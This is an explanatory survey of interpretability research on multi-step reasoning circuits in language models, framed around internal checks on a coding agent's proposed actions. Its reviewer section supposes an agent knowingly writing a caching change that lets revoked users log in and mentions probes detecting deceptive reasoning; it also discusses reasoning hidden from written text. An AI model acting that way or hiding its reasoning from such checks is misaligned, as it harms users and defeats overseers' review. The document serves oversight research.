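# Locating multi-step reasoning circuits in large language models and using them to check actions before approval

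## What a reasoning circuit is and what an internal check would read

A large language model is a neural network that answers questions, writes programs and operates software by continuing text. A reasoning circuit is a set of parts inside such a model, and the connections between them, that together carry out a chain of inference steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, look for these circuits by reading and altering the numbers inside a model while it runs. The interest is partly scientific and partly practical, because people now let models edit code and run commands, and whoever approves an action usually sees only what the model wrote. An internal check would add a second source of evidence by testing the numbers inside the model before its proposed action goes ahead. How much such a check could reveal depends on how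 well researchers can locate the model's reasoning.

### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one new token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again to produce the next.

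Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that much later work relies on. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. So after layer *n* the residual stream is a plain sum:

residual stream after layer *n* = original token vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added

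(This leaves out a rescaling step.) Transformers are fairly convenient to analyze because each part adds its output to a sum, so a researcher can isolate one part's contribution by looking at what it added.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works within a single position. An attention head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and copies a weighted mix of what those positions hold to the current position. The MLP expands the vector at its position into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original size. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position that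 holds "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's residual stream into one raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

### Features and circuits

A model's activations are the numbers inside it while it processes a given text, and its neurons are the individual units in an MLP layer's expanded vector. Trying to work out what each neuron stands for mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still treats this as a hypothesis, because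 polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough dimensions for every concept.

Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour related to that concept.

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features out of a very large stock. Its encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. Training in the standard version minimises

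(squared error of the rebuilt *h*) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in *z*).

The second term pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. Other versions keep only the *k* largest entries, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. Training produces a set of numbered directions without names. A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the texts where it is most active. The label is an inference from examples and can be wrong. A second training run from a different random start may produce a different set of directions.

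Even a perfect list of features would not explain a model's computation, because we also need to know how the features connect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by comparing features to cells. A circuit includes these connections. If we draw the model's whole computation as a graph, with parts or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is the part of the graph that carries out one particular computation.

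The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLP layers. Given the sequence A B C A B, the pair predicts the natural continuation, C. A head in layer 1 copies each token's identity one position forward, so the position of C also carries the information that the previous token was B. At the final B, a head in layer 2 attends to the position carrying that information and raises the logit of the token there, C. Neither head can produce this prediction alone, and the layer 1 head must come first because the layer 2 head uses its output. Heads of the second kind, called induction heads, appeared only in models with at least two attention layers.

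### Activation patching, worked through

Larger models have too many parts for anyone to read a circuit off the weights like this. The standard experiment is activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with one from another prompt and see whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the runs fit together.

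The clean prompt is "The main language of the country whose capital is Lisbon is", and the model continues with "Portuguese". This is a two-hop question. It needs two facts (Lisbon is the capital of Portugal; the main language of Portugal is Portuguese) joined by an item that the prompt never mentions, the bridge entity, here Portugal. The corrupted prompt has "Vienna" in place of "Lisbon", and the model continues with "German". As a measure of the output, take the logit of "Portuguese" minus the logit of "German". Say this comes to 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. For the patched run, the researcher feeds in the Vienna prompt again but overwrites one part's activation with the stored value from the Lisbon run. The score is

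(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted),

so 0 means that the patch did nothing and 1 that it fully restored the Lisbon answer. Repeating the run with one part after another might give this:

| Part patched | Patched logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head in layer 5, at the city's position | −2.0 | 0 |
| The MLP layer in layer 12, at the city's position | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| An attention head in layer 20, at the last position | 1.0 | 0.5 |
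| Another head in layer 20, at the last position | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| The whole residual stream after the top layer, at the last position | 4.0 | 1 |

The scores can't be read as shares of the work, because those for the MLP layer and the first layer-20 head add up to more than 1, as they would if the head carried forward what the MLP layer had computed. The perfect score in the last row is trivial, because the answer is already complete at that point and the patch just copies it. One head has a negative score because restoring its activation pushed the answer further towards German. Individual scores above 1 also occur, and Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can become huge when the clean and corrupted outputs barely differ. If the model gets the clean prompt wrong, a higher score means a more wrong answer; *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) handles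 this by taking the absolute value of the denominator.

Patching only finds parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Both of ours ask for a language, so finding the parts that pick out "language" rather than "currency" would take another pair of prompts. The results also depend on the direction of patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Suppose the answer depends on A and B together, and the corrupted prompt spoils both. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, but spoiling A alone breaks the answer, so only the test for necessity would reveal A. If either A or B is enough, only the test for sufficiency would reveal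 A. Multi-step reasoning often depends on several parts together, but real models also have backups, because some attention heads take over when a researcher disables the one that normally does the job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so an important part looked less important than it was.

How the researcher corrupts the prompt can also change whether a model's memory of a fact seems sharply located or diffuse. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar word with adding random noise to the word's vector, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Noise gave a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak from word swaps.

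Ablation silences a part of the model by setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many texts, so that the researcher can observe what stops working. Unlike patching, it needs no second prompt, but it is less precise because the part loses everything it carried, including the information that the text is in English or that it states a fact.

Once these experiments have produced a candidate circuit, researchers test its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the full model does. One test ablates the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. The reverse test leaves the circuit alone, fills every other part of the model with activations from a corrupted run, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. A faithful circuit does well on both. Barez and colleagues write that in practice a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and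 that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. That is a good start for a scientist, but anyone using the circuit to approve an action has to worry about the unexplained variance.

### Silent and written reasoning

A model can answer the Lisbon question through written or silent reasoning. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it writes out the intermediate steps ("Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, so...") before the answer. In silent reasoning, it computes those steps in its activations and writes only "Portuguese". *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, calls written reasoning explicit and silent reasoning implicit. A correct answer without written steps doesn't prove that the model used Portugal as an intermediate step, because it may have learned a direct association between Lisbon and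 Portuguese.

The transformer's layout limits how many dependent steps a model can reason through silently, because each step needs a later layer than the step it depends on. During a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention head in layer 3 can read earlier positions only as they stood at that same depth. Suppose the parts that link Portugal to Portuguese sit in layer 10, but the model does not identify Portugal until layer 30. It then can't complete the second step in that pass unless it holds another copy of the language fact in a later layer. Writing the word "Portugal" removes this obstacle, because the word enters at the bottom layer on the next forward pass and every layer can use it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this limit to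 argue that a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through written text.

Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest path of elementary operations that a model can complete between one readable token and the next. For a standard transformer it grows in proportion to

*L* × (log *T* + log *D*),

where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the length of the text and *D* the width of the residual stream. Doubling the layers roughly doubles the depth; doubling the text barely changes it. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Those are additions, multiplications and the like, many of which go into a single inference, so the figures are only a loose cap on silent reasoning. The cap also applies only to steps that wait for one another. A layer can do a great many things side by side.

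*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that a refined measure of this limit has grown slowly across open-weight models, mostly in line with their layer counts. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that pass vectors instead of words from one forward pass to the next could raise the limit sharply. Such a model could carry out much longer chains of reasoning without writing them out, and an internal check would have far more to read.

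The prompt also affects which components the model uses. A few-shot prompt contains worked examples, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello →", from which the model can infer that it should repeat the item. A zero-shot prompt gives only an instruction, such as "Repeat the word hello." Given examples, a model may do much of the task by matching and copying the pattern, much as the induction heads do. An instruction alone provides no pattern to copy, so a circuit found with few-shot prompts may not be the one the model uses when it gets only an instruction, which is how people usually give a coding agent its task.

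### What a reviewer would want to know

Suppose a coding agent is asked to speed up a login service. It proposes a change that stores the results of password checks and reuses them. The code is tidy and the tests pass. A reviewer with access to both the code and the agent's activations must decide whether to merge the change.

The simplest thing to read is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether code contains a security hole. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers. The comparison also fits their weakness, because a probe that works shows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it. The probe may even have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned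 labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. Another is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

Suppose that a probe, or a feature labeled "bypassing authentication", is strongly active while the agent writes the change. The agent may have noticed that stored results will let a user in after an administrator has revoked the account, and gone ahead anyway. It may instead be closing an old hole of that kind, or a comment in the file may simply mention bypassing. The flag alone can't distinguish these cases. A circuit would connect the feature to what came before it and to the lines the agent then wrote. If suppressing the feature leaves the proposed code unchanged, the flag is more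 likely to be incidental, although backup components may have compensated for the suppression. If the code changes, the reviewer knows that the feature played a part in the decision, and the rest of the circuit may show what part. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a probe can detect deceptive reasoning, but that it takes interventions to tell whether the detection is a false alarm, and a fuller analysis to understand why the model deceives.

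That extra knowledge isn't always worth the effort of getting it. Where a false alarm means only that a second person reads the code, a probe may be enough. Both kinds of check also require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not normally have. Circuits are also harder to use on long outputs. Newer tools can map the influences among features on one prompt (attribution graphs) or list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce (the Jacobian lens), but most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token. Even a modest code change runs to hundreds of tokens, so somebody has to choose which ones to trace. A flag on a single feature could help by pointing to the lines that may deserve a closer look.

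## Theory and small models trained on reasoning tasks

Researchers have described reasoning circuits most fully in small models they trained themselves, mostly on a single artificial task. Theory helps explain what those models learned because it describes more exactly how a model's layers limit the reasoning it can do without writing out the steps.

### The depth limit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a network of threshold gates can reproduce a transformer's whole forward pass. A threshold gate is a logic gate that counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. Complexity theorists also call these networks circuits, but they mean a mathematical model of computation, not parts of a trained model. As the text gets longer, the network has to get wider but not deeper. The problems that such shallow networks can solve form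 a class named TC⁰. If a problem lies outside TC⁰, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass at every input length, whatever its weights.

Several familiar reasoning problems probably lie outside it, such as deciding whether a set of facts and simple if-then rules contradicts itself, or whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one junction to another. The obvious method for both is to work step by step, using the result of each step to take the next. A transformer instead processes all positions of a text in parallel, which makes it practical to train on huge amounts of data. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

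The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. This is generous to real models, whose precision is fixed. The weaker point is that nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰, so the conclusion is only probable. The recent AI-written proofs in complexity theory have not changed this. Anthropic's proof of November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP settled an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, and TC⁰ is one of those.

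Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) avoided relying on the unproved conjectures in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task is to apply *L* functions in a row, each taking the previous one's output as part of its input. The prompt lists the functions in reverse, so the function needed last comes first. In a standard transformer, no position receives information from later ones, so the positions holding that function have no information about which of its many values will be needed. Later positions can retrieve only a limited amount of information per layer. They proved that *L* layers fail at this task unless the model is very wide, while *L* + 1 layers succeed with a small model. A single layer also succeeds if the model writes out *L* intermediate steps.

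That is a clean result, but it takes hold only at absurd sizes. The theorem applies when

(attention heads) × (dimension of each head) × (bits per number) ≤ *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*),

where *n* is the length of the prompt. Take a two-layer model for which the left side is just 1,000, which is tiny. The prompt would need to be about 10^768 tokens long before the theorem applied to it.

The 2022 theorem also concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so it leaves open what a model of ordinary depth can do with an input of ordinary length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 32 layers can be enough to decide whether two points are connected in any graph of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers can be enough for 2.1 billion points. Every two extra layers double the size of graph the result covers. The paper also shows that 32 layers can be enough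 to simulate a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols one at a time, on 107 symbols, and 80 layers on about 440,000. The model can do this by computing in parallel how short stretches of symbols change the machine's state, then merging the results for neighboring stretches, so the length covered doubles with each round of merging.

These constructions use idealised attention, and the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training will find them. For finite-state machines, training more or less does find them, as the depth that models needed in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments closely matched the theory. This matters for anyone who hopes to rely on written reasoning, because a model with 80 layers can do more than 80 steps without writing them down if the steps can be merged, so a very long chain may never appear in the text. Some problems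 seem to resist merging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results, and expect a model of limited depth to struggle to do much of it in one pass.

Writing out steps raises the limit by an amount that depends on the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, while a number proportional to the length itself is enough to simulate any finite-state machine. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the logarithm is about 10, so the difference is very roughly between a sentence of working and several pages. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought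 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly found that with *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve anything that a network of *T* logic gates can.

### Climbing a tree, one level per layer

Theorems of this kind show what some setting of the weights could compute, but not what training produces. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees and then analysed how it did so. The model has six layers, with one attention head in each, and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. Each prompt lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, as parent-child pairs, followed by a goal (always a leaf, a node without children) and the root. The model has to output the path from the root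 to the goal. It got the entire path right for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees it had not seen in training.

Here is a smaller tree, made up for illustration, with 1 as the root and 8 as the goal:

```
      1
     / \
    4   7
       / \
      9   3
         / \
        2   8
```

The correct output is 7, 3, 8. The first step is the hard one because the model must choose between 4 and 7 in a single forward pass, and the right choice depends on what lies three levels down. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works up from the goal, which involves no choices because every node has only one parent. If it worked down from the root, it would have to explore both branches.

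| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes now held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the last position | 8 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 8 and fetches its parent | 8, 3 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 3 and fetches its parent | 8, 3, 7 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 7 and fetches its parent | 8, 3, 7, 1 |

The chain has now reached the root, where the path starts. The node just below the root is 7, so the model outputs 7. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". They are similar to the induction heads described earlier, but they fetch the token before the match instead of the one after it.

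One of the six layers is used for preparation, so the model can climb at most five edges from a single starting point. Suppose the tree continued below 8 through 5, 11 and 6 to a new goal, 14. The path from 1 to 14 has seven edges, and climbing five from the bottom reaches only 3, one node short of the answer. The model therefore climbs from several places at once. It uses other positions in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, as working memory. One of them might start at 8 and collect 3, 7 and 1 while the last position is still climbing from 14. The model then merges the partial paths at the last position.

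When that isn't enough either, the model looks one step ahead. It identifies the children of the current node and checks whether they are leaves. In the tree above, 4 is a leaf and isn't the goal, so the next step must be 7. If neither child were a leaf, this check wouldn't distinguish between them, and the model would have to guess.

The evidence for the climbing is unusually strong. After the first layer, a probe could recover a whole edge from the child's position with a perfect score of 1.00, but scored only 0.19 from the parent's position. This is expected, because the parent comes first in each pair and its position has no access to what follows. Brinkmann and colleagues then used causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching that tests what an activation represents as well as whether it affects the output. They proposed that the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges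 above the goal. If so, swapping the head's output between two different trees with the same node in that place should do no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100 per cent of its performance under such swaps. On longer paths the account held for the first four layers but not for the last two, where swapping led to confident wrong answers.

A trained transformer can contain a complete multi-step reasoning circuit that people can read. This one would suit an internal check fairly well, because the whole route is present in the activations at the last position before the model writes any of it. A reviewer who could read that position would know which route the model was about to write. But even a model this small uses three methods, and a check based only on the deduction heads would misread the last two layers on the hardest trees.

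The set-up also explains much of the neatness. Brinkmann and colleagues chose a task with an obvious efficient algorithm and trained the model on nothing else, so they had a good idea of what to look for. The tree experiment can't show whether large models trained on ordinary text use the same mechanism. Their training may never have favored deduction heads, and if they have learned them, they may use them alongside many other methods.

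A model can also carry out the same search in its written output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps on the tree task. To find the path from root to goal, the model first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then must detect that it has reached the root and switch to writing the path in reverse. The model uses extra tokens instead of extra layers, and a reviewer could follow the search in those tokens without access to activations.

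### Two-hop facts, learned late

In the tree task, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Much of what a language model reasons about is stored in its weights instead, and reasoning about it is harder. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle", but with random tokens in place of names. The training data included many two-hop facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", which follow from two single facts. They held back other two-hop facts to test whether the model could work them out.

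The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it answered at most 9.2 per cent of the held-back questions correctly, so it had mainly memorised the training data. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on the held-back questions was nearly perfect. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking.

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues combined patching with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to show which token it most resembles. Each question has three tokens: the first entity, the first relation and the second relation. In the finished circuit, the lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity (Michelle) in layer 5 at the position of the first relation. The second relation ("born in") stays at its own position. The upper layers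 then use both to look up the second fact and produce the answer.

Before grokking, the bridge entity was already present in layer 5 at the same position, but replacing the activation there had very little effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly mapping the three tokens directly to a memorised answer, and that the second half of the circuit formed only gradually during the extra training. A probe for "Michelle" would have succeeded both before and after grokking, so it could not have detected this change.

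They think the model switches from memorising to the two-step circuit because the circuit has to store fewer facts. In one version of the experiment, the training data had about 38,000 single facts and 342,000 two-hop facts built from them, a ratio of nine to one. Memorising everything means storing all 380,000. The circuit stores each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first hop and once in the upper layers for the second, so at most 76,000. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. In line with this, the switch came earlier with a stronger penalty or a larger share of two-hop facts. With 18 two-hop facts for every single fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent on held-back questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the dataset without changing the ratio did not bring the switch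 forward in this way.

The need for a second copy also explains where the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues set aside 5 per cent of the single facts and never used them in any two-hop training example. The model learned these facts individually but never learned to combine them, even after 2 million steps. Nothing in training led it to store a copy of them in the upper layers, so they were missing where the second hop is looked up. On a different task, comparing an attribute of two entities, the models did generalise to such facts, because both facts can be looked up in parallel in the lower layers and one copy of each is enough.

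According to Pan and colleagues, Ye and colleagues (2025) saw a similar progression from memorising to generalising, with the second hop again causing persistent trouble. One remedy is to run the same layers several times, so that a single copy of a fact can serve both hops. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined transformers of this kind and found that even a model with the generalising circuit had limited ability to apply its skill to new facts. On familiar kinds of question, models that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as those that had. Some grokked models did not use the circuit, and some models had the circuit without grokking. These results are somewhat at odds with Wang and colleagues' account of a circuit that forms late, but the architectures differ, so both papers may be right about their own models. Either way, high accuracy on unseen questions is not good evidence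 that a model is using a particular circuit.

Pan and colleagues report a result from Yao and colleagues (2025) that the training data needed for silent *k*-hop reasoning grows exponentially with *k*, although starting with short chains and moving on to longer ones reduces the amount considerably. Some growth is expected because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions, by 20 in a world like Wang and colleagues', where each entity has 20 facts. Abramov and colleagues (2025), again as Pan and colleagues describe them, found that natural text often contains too few two-hop facts per single fact to trigger the switch, and that adding artificial ones can make up the shortfall. If this carries over to large models, they should have reliable two-hop circuits for some subjects and memorised answers for others, so a circuit found on questions about capitals might not be the one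 that produces an answer about software libraries. Tests on pretrained models, described later, do find this mixture.

### Models trained to be readable

Brinkmann et al. and Wang et al. obtained readable circuits by using artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses realistic data and constrains the model instead. Training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each part of the model can connect to only a few others. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly every part connects to nearly every other, and a circuit's boundary depends largely on where the researcher decides to stop tracing connections.

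To measure the benefit, the OpenAI researchers pruned each model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do a given task. On average across a set of simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by including more connections. When they instead removed only the circuit's few nodes and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task fell sharply.

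For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes its circuits easier to read but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the OpenAI researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a commercial coding agent has. The tasks involved simple behaviours, not long chains of inference, so the 16-fold figure may not hold for multi-step reasoning.

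A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines individual weights. Explaining a single weight is hard because it can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may fail on another. The study covered a sparse model trained on code, a matched sparse and dense pair trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The zero weights need no explanation, so people can account for a large part of a sparse model weight by weight.

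None of this helps directly with an existing dense model, which is what a company running a coding agent has. In an early attempt to close this gap, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. Each bridge is a linear map that converts one model's activations at a given depth into the other's. Training requires that text prediction still work when the computation crosses a bridge partway through, so that some layers are sparse and others dense. If the bridges are good, a researcher could find a circuit in the sparse model, alter one of its features, carry the change across a bridge and see whether the dense model's behavior changes as predicted. That last step is essential because the two models can have matching activations at every bridge and still compute them differently in between.

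## Interventions on open models that answer without written steps

Llama, Qwen and Mistral are open models, so anyone can download their weights and alter their activations. They learned mostly from ordinary text and were not trained to contain a readable circuit. Researchers typically ask such a model a question that takes two or more steps, make it answer at once, and look for activations that change the answer when altered. If altering part of the model changes the answer, that part matters on the prompts tested. But the model may also have other ways to reach the same answer, and it may use different parts when the question is reworded or requires more steps. Much of the disagreement among these studies is therefore about how far their results generalize.

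### Testing for the bridge entity

In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately on 45,595 prompts of this kind, in three sizes of Llama 2. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described him. If the model works out who the phrase refers to, this probability should be higher with the original wording. At the best layer, it was higher for 71 per cent of song swaps in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 78 per cent in the largest (70 billion),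 compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the name. They shifted the activation in the direction that most increased the score for Stevie Wonder, then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the predictions moved closer in 64 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 61 per cent in the largest. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but not at using the result. Both tests succeeded on about 40 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

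This evidence is weak on average, but it varies widely across the 52 kinds of question tested. For up to 12 of them, the largest model showed strong evidence of both hops. The tests also count a tiny shift in the right direction the same as a decisive one. Yang and colleagues looked for any sign of this route, and they accept that it may not determine the answer.

### First hop early, second hop late

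In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated which layers carry out each hop. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity and Yoko Ono as the answer. They built 82,020 such prompts and, for each of six models, discarded those the model could answer without the song title or without the words "the performer of".

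The researchers read activations with Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model write a description. That prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, x. The researchers overwrite the activation at x with the one from the last token of "Imagine". If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation contained enough information to identify him. This often works in early layers, where the logit lens finds nothing.

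The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity, at the end of the song title | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
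| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity comes first in every model, although the gap in Llama 3 70B is under four of its 80 layers. These averages leave out the questions on which Patchscopes found nothing. Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the end of the song title in only 46 to 75 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same order in a production model, for a question about Dallas.

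The result of the first hop also has to reach the last token, where the model produces its answer. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the song title to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their methods detected relevant information moving from the title to the last token in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

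Models failed some questions even though they could answer both halves separately. In several models, the bridge entity became readable at a later layer on these questions (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9 in Llama 3 8B). Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time the model had identified John Lennon, it had passed the layers that store the name of his spouse. Wang and colleagues had found the same weakness in their small trained models. Late identification can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions.

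The researchers tested the idea with back-patching. They ran the question once and saved the activation at a later layer, such as layer 20. They then ran it again and wrote the saved activation into the same position at an earlier layer, such as layer 5. In this example, the model continues from layer 6 with a result it would normally reach only at layer 20, so it gets a second pass through the layers in between. If those layers store the missing fact, the model should answer correctly.

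Back-patching corrected the answer to 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position patched. However, a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the correct answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which of them worked. With so many attempts, a few successes may be luck. Back-patching is more convincing as a test, because it shows that the model could have answered many of the failed questions if it could use its earlier layers again. Biran and colleagues do not propose it as a practical way to run a model. According to Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the repair permanent by adding a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse information from higher ones, which substantially improved two-hop accuracy.

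### Why a stored fact can be in the wrong place

Back-patching suggests that later layers lack facts that earlier layers have, but it doesn't explain why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the reason by training eight-layer transformers from scratch, because nobody can be sure what a pretrained model has memorised. They followed Wang and colleagues' earlier design, in which some single facts never appear in the two-hop training examples.

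The models eventually learned to use a held-out fact for the first hop when the second hop used an ordinary fact, but they never learned to use one for the second hop. Their first-hop success shows that they had stored the held-out facts and could combine them with ordinary ones, so the second-hop failure must have another cause.

The first hop works because the model learns to represent an entity the same way regardless of which fact leads to it. For example, one question might reach Michelle through "Barack's wife" and another through "Malia's mother". Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 activation for the bridge entity with the activation for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still gave the right answer, and the success rate of the swaps rose together with its accuracy on new two-hop questions.

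The second hop fails because of how the model learns single facts. When it trains on "Michelle was born in 1964", the lower layers retrieve 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive Michelle and "born in" separately and must look up the year themselves, which training on the single fact never required. In support of this account, a single linear map from layer 5 to the final layer reproduced the model's computation almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

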